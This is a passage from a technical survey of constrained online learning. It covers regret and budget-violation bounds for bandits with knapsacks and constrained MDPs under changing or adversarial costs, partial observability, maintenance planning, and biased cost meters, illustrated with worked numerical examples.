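*Adversarial Bandits with Knapsacks* (Immorlica, Sankararaman and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the difficulty with two options and one resource. The process lasts at most $T$ rounds and has a budget of $T/2$. In each round the learner either idles, which earns and uses nothing, or acts, which uses one unit. Acting earns 1/2 per round in the first half. In the second half it earns either 1 in every round or 0 in every round, and the learner finds out which only when that half begins.

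The benchmark is the best fixed mix, the single probability of acting that someone who knew all the rewards in advance would choose. If the rewards in the second half are 0, the best choice is to act in every round, which uses up the budget halfway through and gives a total reward of $T/4$. If they are 1, acting with probability 1/2 throughout gives $T/8 + T/4 = 3T/8$.

Suppose the learner spends a share $y$ of its budget in the first half. It earns $yT/4$ there and, if the second half pays, another $(1-y)T/2$. The best mix's reward divided by the learner's is then

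$$\frac{1}{y} \;\text{ if the second half pays 0}, \qquad\qquad \frac{3/8}{1/2 - y/4} \;\text{ if it pays 1}.$$

Spending more early lowers the first ratio and raises the second. Both equal 5/4 at $y = 0.8$, so no algorithm does better than 5/4 in both cases. With 10,000 rounds and 5,000 units, this means spending 4,000 units early. The learner then earns 2,000 in the first case, where the best mix earns 2,500, and 3,000 in the second, where the best mix earns 3,750.

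However the learner divides its budget, it loses at least $T/16$ in one of the two cases, so its regret grows in proportion to $T$. Faster learning wouldn't help, because the ratio of 5/4 remains even if the learner sees what both options would yield before it chooses in each round. A resource price doesn't help either, because the right price during the first half is above 1/2 if the second half yields reward and below 1/2 if it doesn't, and the learner can't yet tell which case it is in.

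A scarcer budget makes the problem harder. For a budget $B$, Immorlica and colleagues divide the process into $T/B$ phases of $B$ rounds. Acting earns $B/T$ per round in the first phase, $2B/T$ in the second and so on, but after any phase the reward may drop to zero for good. If it lasts for $\tau$ phases, the best fixed mix acts with probability $1/\tau$ and earns $B^2(\tau+1)/(2T)$. The learner doesn't know $\tau$, so it does best by making the ratio equal for every possible $\tau$. To do this, it spends $1/(2j)$ times as much in phase $j$ as in the first phase, for every $j \ge 2$. The ratio is then

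$$\frac12\Big(1 + 1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots + \frac{B}{T}\Big),$$

which grows like $\tfrac12\ln(T/B)$. With $B = T/2$ there are two phases and the formula gives 5/4 again. If the budget grows no faster than $T^{1-\alpha}$ for some fixed $\alpha > 0$, the ratio is at least of order $\log T$.

Immorlica and colleagues match this order with a version of their game between actions and resource prices. With one resource, this version earns at least $1/\ln T$ of the best mix's reward, apart from lower-order losses. Over a million rounds, that is about 7%.

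If the budget $B$ grows in proportion to $T$, a constant ratio is possible. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Primal-Dual Methods in Bandits with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints*, prove a ratio of $1 + 1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the margin by which some action stays under the per-round limit in every round. Idling has a margin of $B/T$, so the ratio becomes $1 + T/B$. For $B = T/2$, the ratio is 3 for any $T$. Under their bound, total consumption can exceed the budget by order $\sqrt T$, but a reserve of that size is a negligible share of the budget.

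| $T/B$ | Lowest ratio any algorithm can guarantee is at least | $1 + T/B$ | $\ln T$ for a million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.25 | 3 | 13.8 |
| 10 | 1.96 | 11 | 13.8 |
| 100 | 3.09 | 101 | 13.8 |

The constant ratio is therefore the better guarantee for generous budgets and the logarithmic one for scarce budgets.

All these ratios depend on the plan the learner is compared with. Immorlica and colleagues show that the ratio is at least $T/B^2$ for budgets below $\sqrt T$ when that plan can change its actions from round to round. In their example, acting gives a reward of 1 in only one of the $T/B$ phases and nothing in the others. With 10,000 rounds and a budget of 10, a plan made in hindsight uses its whole budget in that phase and earns at least 100 times as much as the learner can guarantee.

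### When regret and violation cannot both stay small

The knapsack learner loses reward because its process stops. Letting a learner overspend temporarily does not remove the conflict between reward and budget if costs can change arbitrarily. Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009) prove this in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints*, using a game in which the learner chooses between two actions while an opponent sets the conditions. The learner's long-run average cost must not exceed a limit.

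| | Easy round | Hard round |
|---|---|---|
| Run | earns 1, 1 unit under the limit | earns 1, 1 unit over the limit |
| Hold back | earns 0, 1 unit under the limit | loses 1, 1 unit under the limit |

Let $q$ be the share of hard rounds. If $q$ is at most 1/2, a policy chosen in hindsight can run in every round. It overspends in hard rounds, makes up for it in easy ones and earns 1 per round. If $q$ is higher, the policy can run with probability $1/(2q)$, which earns $\tfrac12 + \tfrac1{2q} - q$ per round. The reward falls to 0 when every round is hard.

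The opponent makes rounds hard for as long as the learner has run in more than three quarters of all rounds so far. It then adds the same number of easy rounds and starts again. If the learner's share never falls to three quarters, the hard rounds never end. In the long run, the learner exceeds the limit by at least half a unit per round, so its violation grows in proportion to $T$.

If the learner does hold back, it loses reward instead. At the end of each cycle, exactly half of all rounds have been hard, so the hindsight policy earns 1 per round. The last hard stretch ended at least halfway through these rounds, and by then the learner had held back in at least a quarter of the rounds so far. It has therefore held back in at least an eighth of all rounds. Holding back earns nothing, so the learner's average reward is at most 7/8 and its regret is at least $T/8$.

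Regret and violation therefore can't both grow more slowly than $T$, even if underspending in some rounds cancels overspending in others. The hindsight policy can overspend in hard rounds because it is chosen with the knowledge that enough easy ones will follow, while the learner has to guess. Mannor and colleagues also show that, for a single constraint, the highest target a learner can attain is the closed convex hull of the hindsight reward, which is the largest convex function of $q$ that never exceeds it. In this game, that is $1-q$. If half the rounds are hard, the learner can guarantee an average reward of 1/2 per round, while the hindsight policy averages 1.

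If only rewards change and average costs stay fixed, the obstacle disappears. The same mixes of actions meet the limit for every $q$, and the reward of each mix is linear in $q$. The hindsight reward is the maximum of these linear functions, so it is already convex and a learner can attain it. Qiu and colleagues prove their $\sqrt T$ bounds in this setting.

The two-option example, in which acting always uses one unit and only its reward changes, does not contradict this, because the benchmarks differ. A knapsack competitor can use up the whole budget by the halfway point, but a policy that must keep its average use at 1/2 per round for the entire process cannot. A learner that acts with probability 1/2 throughout has no regret against the best policy under that average-use limit, whatever the rewards in the second half.

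### What it costs to move the price

Even when a learner can track the changes, an accumulating price has to pay for each move in overspending. Under the plain dual update, over any stretch of episodes from $a$ to $b$,

$$\lambda_{b+1} - \lambda_a \;\le\; \eta\sum_{t=a}^{b}\big[V_c^{\pi_t} - B\big]_+ .$$

A rise of $\Delta$ in the dual variable therefore requires overspends that add up to at least $\Delta/\eta$. With the usual step size $\eta = 1/\sqrt T$, $N$ separate rises of this size add at least $N\Delta\sqrt T$ to the strong violation. Later falls in the dual variable don't reduce this total.

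Suppose clean fuel in the two-mode factory sometimes becomes more expensive, so that clean production earns 3 instead of 6. The best policy still mixes the modes equally, but the price that makes them equally profitable rises from 4/3 to 7/3. Over 10,000 episodes the step size is 0.01, so each such rise in the price takes at least 100 units of overspend. If fuel costs alternate every 500 episodes, the price must rise ten times, and strong violation is at least 1,000 units even if the policy never oscillates otherwise. Weak violation never exceeds about 235 units if the price starts at zero and the factory always runs the more profitable mode.

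The price also takes time to move. A dirty episode is only 1.5 units over budget, so a rise of 1 takes at least 67 episodes. For a run of a million episodes, the recommended step falls to 0.001, and the same rise takes at least 667 episodes. If fuel costs still change every 500 episodes, the price cannot complete that rise before they change again. In general, the price can complete at most order $\sqrt T$ rises of a given size in $T$ episodes, and with that many rises the strong violation is already proportional to $T$.

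A larger step size makes each rise cheaper, but it increases the term $\eta H^2T/2$ in the regret bound from the stable case. Setting this term equal to the cost of the rises, $N\Delta/\eta$, gives

$$\eta = \frac1H\sqrt{\frac{2N\Delta}{T}}, \qquad \frac{N\Delta}{\eta} = H\sqrt{\frac{N\Delta T}{2}}.$$

If we substitute the factory's largest overspend, 1.5, for $H$, the best step for the ten rises is about 0.03, and the minimum strong violation drops from 1,000 to about 335 units. But the operator has to know in advance how much the price will need to rise in total.

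The inequality applies only to prices that accumulate past overspending. CPD-PO's price has only two values and can jump to the higher one after a single overspend, but the proof of CPD-PO's bounds assumes that average costs don't change.

### Gradual drift

Ding and Lavaei (2023), in *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints*, prove bounds for CMDPs in which rewards, costs and transition probabilities may change between episodes, provided that the total change is not too large. They compare the learner with the best budgeted policy for each episode, so the benchmark adapts to every change. Unlike the hindsight policy of Mannor and colleagues, this benchmark has to meet the budget in every episode.

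Two totals measure how much conditions change. The first adds up how far the rewards, costs and transition probabilities move from each episode to the next. The second adds up how far the best policy moves. Neither total implies a bound on the other. In the factory with changing fuel costs, for example, the rewards change but the best policy doesn't. Let $D$ be the sum of the two totals. If conditions change abruptly $S$ times and are otherwise constant, $D$ is at most of order $SH$.

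The algorithm is an optimistic primal-dual method with two kinds of restart. It discards its old data every $W$ episodes, because that data may no longer be valid. It also resets the policy to equal probabilities every $L$ episodes, so that no action's probability becomes too small to recover when conditions change. It keeps the dual variable across restarts.

A longer data window reduces noise but keeps outdated measurements in the estimates for longer. With $W$ episodes of data, random errors are of order $1/\sqrt W$ per episode, or $T/\sqrt W$ in total. A change in conditions can distort the estimates for up to $W$ episodes, so outdated data add an error of up to order $WD$ in total. Setting $W = (T/D)^{2/3}$ makes both errors of order $T^{2/3}D^{1/3}$.

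For finitely many states and actions, Ding and Lavaei's full bound on both regret and weak violation is

$$\tilde O\Big(\frac{1}{\xi}\,|\mathcal S|^{2/3}|\mathcal A|^{1/3}H^{5/2}\,T^{2/3}D^{1/3}\Big),$$

where $\xi$ is a Slater gap that exists in every episode. Take the toy factory with 10 states and 3 actions, 10,000 episodes, and totals of 10 each for the environment and the best policy. The formulas, without constants, then tell the learner to discard its data about every 670 episodes and to reset its policy about every 63.

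The bound becomes linear in $T$ when $D$ grows in proportion to $T$, as it does when changes recur at a fixed rate, such as a shift in demand every season. The bound then allows an average overspend per episode proportional to $(D/T)^{1/3}$, which does not shrink however long the factory learns. If conditions change half as fast, the allowed overspend falls by only 21%. In the version for large state spaces, where the model is linear in known features, the bounds are of order $T^{3/4}D^{1/3}$, so they become linear when $D$ is only of order $T^{3/4}$.

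The constants are also large. With 7 steps and a gap of 1 unit, the toy factory's bound is tighter than the trivial limit of 7 units per episode only if $D/T$ is below about one in 1.9 million, even ignoring logarithms and numerical factors. For $D = 10$, that requires about 19 million episodes.

The operator must know in advance the number of episodes, upper bounds on both totals, the budget for each episode and a Slater gap that holds throughout. If no such gap exists, the operator must instead know how much costs and transition probabilities will change between restarts. Ding and Lavaei suggest that forecasts could provide this information in energy systems and supply chains.

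The forecast matters because, without a gap, the Lagrange multiplier has no upper limit, and a very large multiplier would magnify any error in the cost estimates. The algorithm therefore lowers its cost estimates by an allowance for the change since the last restart. It also adds a quadratic term that keeps the multiplier small, as in the regularised methods. The designer can then bound both regret and violation at order $T^{3/4}D^{1/3}$, or lower the regret bound to order $T^{2/3}D^{1/3}$ and accept a higher violation bound of order $T^{5/6}D^{1/3}$.

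Ding and Lavaei use a step size of $1/\sqrt T$ for the dual variable, so their algorithm also incurs violation when that variable has to move. Their bound is consistent with this because it limits only weak violation. They justify this measure with applications in which supply has to match demand only in the long run.

### When costs can change arbitrarily

Without any limit on change, researchers settle for a fraction of the best reward. Let $\rho$ now be the largest margin that a single policy can keep under the budget in every episode, whatever happens. Any other policy exceeds the budget by at most $H$. A learner that follows the other policy with probability $w$ and the safe one otherwise therefore has an expected overspend of at most

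$$wH - (1-w)\rho,$$

which is zero for $w = \rho/(\rho+H)$. This mixture stays within budget in every episode and, since rewards are never negative, earns at least a fraction $\rho/(\rho+H)$ of what the other policy earns. With 7 steps and a margin of 1 unit, the fraction is 1/8. With a margin of 3.5 units, it is 1/3.

*Best-of-Both-Worlds Policy Optimization for CMDPs with Bandit Feedback* (Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues, 2025) shows that a primal-dual learner can achieve this fraction, up to a constant factor, without knowing the safe policy or $\rho$. The benchmark is the best policy that meets the budget on average in hindsight. Weak violation stays at order $\sqrt T$. "Best of both worlds" means that the same algorithm also has the usual guarantees when costs come from a fixed distribution. Regret and weak violation are then both of order $\sqrt T$ if the margin is large enough, and $T^{3/4}$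 otherwise.

The main difficulty is keeping the Lagrange multipliers bounded without knowing $\rho$. After every update, the algorithm spreads a share $1/T$ of each state's weight evenly over all actions. This ensures that the policy updates do almost as well as any fixed policy over every stretch of episodes, not only over the whole run. If the multipliers stayed large for long, the policy would have passed over a safe alternative for longer than this guarantee allows. From this, Stradi and colleagues prove that the multipliers for $m$ budgets never add up to more than $112mH^2/\rho^2$.

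The proof requires the margin $\rho$ to be at least $T^{-1/8}H\sqrt{112m}$. Since $\rho$ can't exceed $H$, the proof requires at least $112^4$, or about 157 million, episodes even with a single budget. If $\rho$ is half of $H$, it requires about 40 billion. With fewer episodes, the theorem doesn't guarantee any fraction of the reward under arbitrary costs.

A weaker benchmark avoids the impossibility result. If the benchmark policy must meet the budget in every episode, the same algorithm has regret and weak violation of order $\sqrt T$ even under arbitrary costs, or $T^{3/4}$ if the margin is too small. In the game of Mannor and colleagues with equally many hard and easy rounds, such a policy can run only half the time and earns 1/4 per round, while the policy that meets the limit on average earns 1. An algorithm can therefore have low regret against the first policy and still earn much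 less than the second. Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues (2019), in *Cautious regret minimization*, had already used a weaker benchmark to get around the same result in online convex optimisation.

Other algorithms need no Slater gap to limit violation. The one in *Beyond Slater's Condition*, by Stradi and colleagues, uses no multiplier and keeps weak violation at order $\sqrt T$ under arbitrary costs. It maintains a set of policies that appear to meet the budget and updates the current policy within that set. While measured violation stays below a threshold, the algorithm weights all past measurements equally. Above the threshold, it gives recent measurements more weight so that the set follows the changed costs. Bernasconi and colleagues use the same design for bandits.

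The reward guarantee still depends on a margin. Let $\sigma$, between 0 and 1, be the margin below the limit that some policy keeps at every step it can reach, in every episode. The algorithm is guaranteed a fraction $\sigma/(1+\sigma)$ of the best reward possible with no budget, minus a loss of order $\sqrt T$. If idling uses nothing and the limit is 0.5 units per step, then $\sigma = 0.5$ and the fraction is 1/3. If $\sigma = 0$, the guaranteed fraction is 0, so the learner might keep to its budget and earn nothing.

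With the constants in the theorem, the threshold is too high to matter in practice. For the toy factory, with a permitted failure probability of 5%, the threshold is about 13 million units after 10,000 episodes, but the factory can overspend by at most 70,000 units in that time. It would need more than 600 million episodes before its violation could reach the threshold. To detect changes sooner, an operator would have to lower the threshold to a level the proof doesn't cover.

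Stradi and colleagues compared the algorithm with OptCMDP and OptPrimalDual-CMDP in a simulated environment with fixed distributions. Its regret was similar to OptCMDP's, and it violated the constraints less than either of them.

### Bounds that depend on how much costs change

A learner's guarantees can weaken gradually as costs go from fixed to arbitrary. In *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints*, Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues (2024) measure change by adding up how far each episode's average costs are from the fixed averages that best fit the whole process. They do the same for rewards and call the larger total the *corruption*, $C$. They prove bounds of order $\sqrt T + C$ on regret and on strong violation in CMDPs. The benchmark is the best policy that meets the budget on average in hindsight, so $C$ must be able to grow in proportion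 to $T$, or the bounds would contradict Mannor and colleagues' result.

The same changes can rank very differently by corruption and by drift. Suppose the average cost of one action in one state changes by 0.2 units at some point during 10,000 episodes, and everything else stays the same.

| Change in the cost | Cost drift | Corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Higher in one episode only | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Permanently higher from halfway | 0.2 | 1,000 |
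| Steady rise over the whole process | 0.2 | 500 |
| Switches back and forth every 100 episodes | 20 | 1,000 |

A factory that replaces a furnace once has little drift but a lot of corruption. A learner with restarts can discard data from the old furnace, while one that assumes a single true cost treats half its data as errors. The corruption bound is better for isolated faults in the measurements or the machines. However, the two guarantees are not directly comparable, because Ding and Lavaei's benchmark can change each episode but must always meet the budget.

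If $C$ is known, the learner only has to add $C/n$ to the usual margin of error in its confidence intervals, because corrupted measurements can shift an action's average by at most that much after $n$ visits. If $C$ is unknown, Stradi and colleagues run several copies of the algorithm with different guesses for $C$, while a master algorithm learns which copy to follow. It scores each copy by its reward minus a penalty for exceeding the budget, with no credit for staying under it.

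In this result, changing rewards also add to $C$, so the bound is useless if rewards change arbitrarily, even when costs are stable. Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues (2026), in *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs*, remove this weakness for bandits by counting only changes in costs toward $C$. They assume that some option stays strictly within the limit in every round. If the learner sees the cost of every action after each round, regret and strong violation are both of order $\sqrt T + C$.

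If the learner sees only the cost of the action it took, strong violation is still of order $\sqrt T + C$, but regret rises to order $\sqrt T + C\sqrt T$. With $C = 100$ and 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, the violation bound is 200 and the regret bound is 10,100, which exceeds the largest possible regret. Regret rises because corrupted measurements can make a good action look too costly, and the learner then stops collecting the data that would correct the mistake.

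Longer exploration reduces this problem but increases violation. The algorithm first tries each action about $T^\beta$ times, which gives regret of order $T^\beta + CT^{1-\beta}$ and strong violation of order $T^\beta + C$ for any $\beta \ge 1/2$. Raising $\beta$ from 1/2 to 3/4 in the example lowers the regret bound from 10,100 to 2,000 and raises the violation bound from 200 to 1,100.

The impossibility results for bandits also apply to CMDPs, because a bandit problem is a CMDP with one state and one step. Upper bounds for bandits don't automatically apply to CMDPs. The 2024 corruption bound, the drift bounds and the 2025 guarantees for a fraction of the reward already cover CMDPs, but the 2026 theorems cover only bandits. Stradi and colleagues remark that learners handle unknown constraints in essentially the same way in both settings, which makes an extension to CMDPs plausible. Even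 for bandits, they don't know whether the extra factor of $\sqrt T$ in the regret is necessary. They conjecture that when $C$ is of order $\sqrt T$, no algorithm can keep both regret and strong violation at order $\sqrt T$.

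## Budgets when the state or the cost is not fully observed

So far, the learners could observe the state and measure their resource use. In practice, a controller may have no measurement of a machine's wear, and its meter may miss some of the emissions. Primal-dual methods have weaker guarantees when the state is hidden, but the principle still holds if the policy can use its memory. A faulty meter is a more serious problem because the multiplier responds only to recorded emissions.

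### Acting on a belief

In a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), the controller receives an observation $o$, such as a sensor reading, instead of the state $s$. The probability of $o$ depends on $s$. A constrained POMDP adds a budget on expected cost. *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (2022) uses this definition for agents that learn from images.

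From its observations and past actions, the controller can compute a *belief* $b$, which gives the probability of each hidden state. After an action $a$ and a new observation $o$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

$$b'(s') = \frac{\Pr(o \mid s',a)\,\sum_s p(s' \mid s,a)\, b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid b,a)}.$$

The sum predicts the next state, and the first factor corrects the prediction using the observation. Suppose that, after allowing for the latest year of wear, a bridge component has a 70% chance of being intact, a 20% chance of minor damage, an 8% chance of major damage and a 2% chance of severe damage. An inspector then reports major damage. *Deep reinforcement learning driven inspection and maintenance planning under incomplete information* (Andriotis and Papakonstantinou, 2020) uses an inspection model in which the probability of such a report is 2% for an intact component, 9% for minor damage,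 70% for major damage and 13% for severe damage. The updated probabilities of the four states are 15%, 20%, 62% and 3%, so there is still a 35% chance that the component has only minor damage or none.

The belief contains everything in the history that matters for future rewards and costs, so a planner can treat it as the state. But there are infinitely many possible beliefs, and computing one requires the transition and observation probabilities, which a learner doesn't know at the start.

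### Why duality survives with memory

A policy can also use the history directly, the full list of observations and actions so far. Because the history is fully observed, treating each history as a separate state turns a constrained POMDP into an ordinary CMDP. The expected cost of an action is then its average cost over the hidden states, weighted by the belief.

The earlier argument for strong duality under full observation averaged the visit frequencies of two policies. It carries over because the history includes the controller's own past actions, from which the controller can work out how to continue a mixture it has started. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* (Khan and Subramanian, 2023) proves strong duality for infinite-horizon tasks with discounted, bounded costs, finitely many actions and countably many observations. If some policy is strictly within budget, a finite optimal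 Lagrange multiplier also exists.

However, the number of histories grows exponentially with time. The toy factory has 10 states, 3 actions and 7 daily steps. If the agent sees one of 5 possible sensor readings each day instead of the state, there are $5^7 \cdot 3^6$, or about 57 million, possible histories on the last day alone.

Learning can also take exponentially many samples. Suppose the controller chooses one of three actions each day, only one sequence of actions leads to a reward, and the controller sees nothing useful before the last step. It may then have to try all $3^7 = 2{,}187$ possible week-long sequences, or about $2\times10^{14}$ sequences for a 30-day month. This is a worst case, but any guarantee that avoids it needs an assumption about how much the observations reveal.

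### A generator without memory

A controller that acts only on its current observation avoids the large state space but can lose strong duality. Suppose a generator can run in two periods that look identical to the controller. Starting it emits 1 unit, whether it runs for one period or both. It delivers 1 unit of useful output only if it runs in both periods. The budget is 0.5 units of expected emissions.

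A policy without memory must run with the same probability $p$ in both periods. On average, it delivers $p^2$ and emits $1-(1-p)^2 = 2p - p^2$. The budget therefore allows $p$ up to $1 - 1/\sqrt2 \approx 0.293$.

| Policy | Expected output | Expected emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Never run | 0 | 0 |
| Run with probability 0.293 in each period | 0.086 | 0.5 |
| Always run | 1 | 1 |
| Toss a coin in the first period, then repeat the action | 0.5 | 0.5 |

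The last policy has to remember one action. No policy within budget can do better, because the generator delivers nothing in episodes where it emits nothing.

The Lagrangian for policies without memory is

$$L(p,\lambda) = p^2 - \lambda\big(2p - p^2 - \tfrac12\big).$$

The Lagrangian is convex in $p$, so its maximum is at one of the endpoints. Never running gives $\lambda/2$ and always running gives $1 - \lambda/2$. The larger of the two is lowest at $\lambda = 1$, where both equal 0.5. The dual value is therefore 0.5, while the best policy without memory earns 0.086.

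A primal-dual method runs the generator in both periods while the Lagrange multiplier is below 1, and in neither while it is above 1. In the long run it alternates between the two, delivering 0.5 and emitting 0.5 per episode on average. These averages are as good as those of the policy with memory, and weak violation stays bounded. But the generator exceeds the budget by 0.5 in every second episode, so strong violation grows as $T/4$.

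The two-mode factory also switched back and forth, but it had a fixed policy with the right averages, and damping could lead the method to that policy. The generator has no such policy without memory. The entropy bonus makes the best $p$ change continuously around a price of 1 only if its strength $\tau$ is at least 1/2. The bonus can then reach 0.69, more than the best achievable output. With $\tau = 0.1$, the best policies at that price still run the generator almost always or almost never.

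An operator can get the right averages by randomly choosing "always" or "never" before each episode, but the controller must then store the choice until the second period. The classical guarantees for mixtures of training policies rely on this memory.

The same gap appears if two operators who cannot communicate replace the two periods. Each decides whether to run one half of the plant. The plant emits 1 unit in total if either or both halves run, but it delivers only if both do. If the operators randomise independently, the best they can earn within budget is again 0.086, and the dual value is again 0.5. Khan and Subramanian also state their theorem for teams that randomise independently, but this example contradicts that version. A coin flip that both operators can see would close the gap. *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Multi-Year Asset Management Under Budget Constraints*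 (Fard and Yuan, 2025) cites a 2024 hardness result by Chen, Zhou and Huang as a warning that such gaps may persist when each agent has its own policy.

### Planning with a known model

Most earlier theory on constrained POMDPs is about planning, where the transition and observation probabilities are known. Without a budget, the optimal value is a piecewise linear function of the belief. Exact planners compute all its pieces, which quickly becomes intractable. *Point-based* planners compute values only at a sample of beliefs that the controller can reach. Andriotis and Papakonstantinou report that point-based planners handle systems with up to thousands of states and hundreds of actions and observations, and that researchers have extended both exact and point-based planners to budgets.

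Another approach solves a series of problems without a budget and uses a linear programme to combine the resulting policies. The programme mixes the policies found so far to stay within budget, and its resource prices define the next problem. In the generator example, it would find the policies "always" and "never" and give each a weight of one half. The approach works for systems with many components if only the budget connects them and their states, actions and costs are otherwise independent.

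Tree search plans from the current belief by simulating possible futures. In 2018, Lee and colleagues proposed a cost-limited version that needs only a simulator, not explicit probabilities. Under additional assumptions, it converges as the number of simulations goes to infinity, but they did not bound its overspending after a finite number.

### The first bound for a learner

Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, prove what they describe as the first finite-time bounds on both lost reward and constraint violation for a learner in a constrained POMDP. Their policy uses only the last $l$ actions and $l+1$ observations. They treat each such window as a state and apply a primal-dual method with mirror descent and a capped Lagrange multiplier.

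The proof assumes *filter stability*, which means that old information loses importance at a steady rate. If two histories lead to different beliefs, adding the same action and observation to both must shrink the distance between the beliefs by at least a fraction $\kappa$. The assumption fails if, for example, a test on the first day shows whether a furnace is cracked and no later observation does. A controller with a short window would then lose the test result.

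Under this assumption, forgetting changes the expected reward or cost of a policy by at most

$$\delta(l) = \frac{2(1-\kappa)^l}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Let $B'$ be the budget that the algorithm uses and $\xi'$ the guaranteed Slater gap of the window model. After $K$ policy updates, the average violation is at most of order

$$\big[B' - B + \delta(l)\big]_+ + (1+\xi')\,\varepsilon_{\text{est}} + \sqrt{\frac{\log|\mathcal A|}{K}},$$

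if we treat $\gamma$ as a constant. The error $\varepsilon_{\text{est}}$ comes from estimating the values of policies. More data reduce part of it, but another part remains because the learner collects its data in the real environment and not in the simplified one with windows as states. For a fixed window, the guarantee on total violation therefore contains a term proportional to $K$ in addition to the usual $\sqrt K$.

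A safety margin can remove the first term. If the budget is tightened to $B' = B - \delta(l)$, every policy that meets $B'$ in the window model also meets $B$ in reality. The margin requires a Slater gap of more than $2\delta(l)$ and a known $\kappa$, and it does not remove the estimation error.

The window may have to be long. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and each step halves the distance between beliefs. The largest possible discounted cost is 10, but a window of 4 actions gives $\delta(4) = 12.5$, so the bound is uninformative. Reducing $\delta$ below 0.1 requires a window of 11 actions. With 5 observations and 4 actions, there are about $10^{15}$ windows of that length, and the algorithm stores a separate set of action probabilities for each.

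The learner observes the true reward and cost of every step, but not the state. Khan and Subramanian make the same assumption for their learning method. The violation bound covers only weak violation and does not apply to the final policy. To turn this bound into a number of samples, Zaccaria and colleagues have to assume that all policies keep exploring enough, which their updates do not ensure.

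The method was tested on a 49-cell grid where the agent receives one of five labels, such as "edge" or "near-hazard", instead of its position. The label is wrong in 8% of steps. With windows of up to 4 actions and up to 10,000 updates, average lost reward and violation approached zero, and longer windows brought them closer. The main experiment computed policy values exactly, so it tests the effects of forgetting and the price updates, but not the effects of learning from limited data.

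### Maintaining bridges and roads under a budget

Infrastructure maintenance fits this setting because engineers cannot see all the damage and must pay for inspections. Andriotis and Papakonstantinou simulated a system of 10 components over 50 years. Each year, every component has five options that combine inspection with no repair, a partial repair or a replacement, which gives almost 10 million joint actions. Each component has its own neural network, which chooses that component's action from the beliefs about all components. A shared critic estimates the total cost during training.

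The spending cap for each five-year cycle is strict, so the state includes the amount already spent, and any action that would exceed the cap is replaced with "do nothing". This is easy to track because past spending is always known. The limit on risk, the expected losses from damage and failure over the whole 50 years, is handled with a Lagrange multiplier, because enforcing it through the state would require tracking the whole distribution of future losses.

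Without limits on money or risk, the learned policy was cheaper than every conventional maintenance rule tested. The best of these rules was to inspect when failure risk passes a threshold and repair according to the result, and it cost 42% more than the learned policy over the 50 years.

Budget caps ranged from 5% to 30% of the cost of rebuilding the system, and those above 25% made almost no difference. The policy made fewer inspections under tighter caps, probably because frequent inspections would leave too little money for replacements. In the simulation, replacing a component costs 10% of the rebuilding cost and inspecting one costs 0.15%, so inspecting all ten components every year uses 7.5% over a five-year cycle. Under a 15% cap, the remaining 7.5% would not cover even one replacement. Lowering the cap from 20% to 15% raised risk considerably but saved little on maintenance over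 the 50 years.

Tighter risk limits, by contrast, raised spending on maintenance but hardly changed spending on inspections, because frequently repaired components are usually in good condition. When the limit was below twice the rebuilding cost, the policies needed so many replacements that the researchers considered them unrealistic.

*Multi-agent deep reinforcement learning with centralized training and decentralized execution* (Saifullah, Papakonstantinou and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to almost 100 road sections and bridges in Hampton Roads, Virginia. Each component's network now takes as input only the belief about its own component and the spending so far. Multipliers enforce official limits on the share of roads and bridges in poor condition. The paper reports that the learned policies met the limits and clearly outperformed current practice in simulation.

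In both systems, the networks draw their actions independently, as the two generator operators do, so strong duality is not guaranteed. The networks can still coordinate to some extent through the information they share.

The multipliers also limit only averages. Tabas, Zamzam and Zhang (2022), in *Interpreting Primal-Dual Algorithms for Constrained Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, show how to limit the frequency of bad states for agents that act on local observations. Instead of the cost $c$, the multiplier applies to

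$$\mathbf 1[c \ge \alpha] - \delta,$$

which is $1-\delta$ when the cost reaches a threshold $\alpha$ and $-\delta$ otherwise. Once this average is zero or less, the system spends at most a share $\delta$ of its time at or above the threshold, with early steps counting more than later ones. The share of runs that ever reach it can be much higher.

If the condition of every asset is known, a multiplier may be unnecessary. Fard and Yuan plan sewer maintenance with one network that sets annual budgets and another that ranks the assets. A linear programme then adjusts the plan to fit the budget.

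### A meter that misses emissions

All these methods need correct costs. Suppose a meter fails to record a share $\beta$ of emissions, so that true emissions $c$ appear as $(1-\beta)c$. If the budget is binding, the price settles where recorded emissions equal $B$. True emissions are then

$$\frac{B}{1-\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, this is 11.1% over budget in every episode. The two-mode factory, with its budget of 2.5, would emit 2.78 units per episode and run dirty 59% of the time instead of 50%. Over 10,000 episodes it would exceed its budget by about 2,780 units. It would also earn 8.37 per episode instead of 8, so the violation would not show up in reward regret.

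The usual violation proof still holds for the recorded figures. Let $\hat g_t$ be the recorded overspend in episode $t$. Converting recorded emissions into true ones gives

$$W(T) = \frac{1}{1-\beta}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \hat g_t \;+\; \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\,B\,T .$$

A primal-dual method can keep the first term at order $\sqrt T$, but it cannot affect the second, which grows in proportion to $T$. A margin that shrinks over time helps only at first, because the bias does not shrink.

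A permanent margin works only if the operator knows $\beta$. Setting the factory's budget to 2.25 recorded units would correct a 10% bias exactly. If the meter were accurate, this budget would leave 0.25 units of allowed carbon unused per episode and reduce profit by 0.33 at the optimal price of 4/3. An error in $\beta$ thus causes either violation or regret proportional to $T$.

The bias can also differ between actions. Suppose clean production really emits 5 units, but 4 of them leak out before they reach the meter. The factory would still mix the two modes equally and record 2.5 units, while emitting 4.5. Tightening the budget would increase actual emissions by moving production to the leaking mode.

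Random errors do much less harm if they average out to zero. If the errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.5 units per episode, the total error after 10,000 episodes has a standard deviation of only 50 units. The guarantees for multipliers in operation therefore required unbiased measurements but not exact ones.

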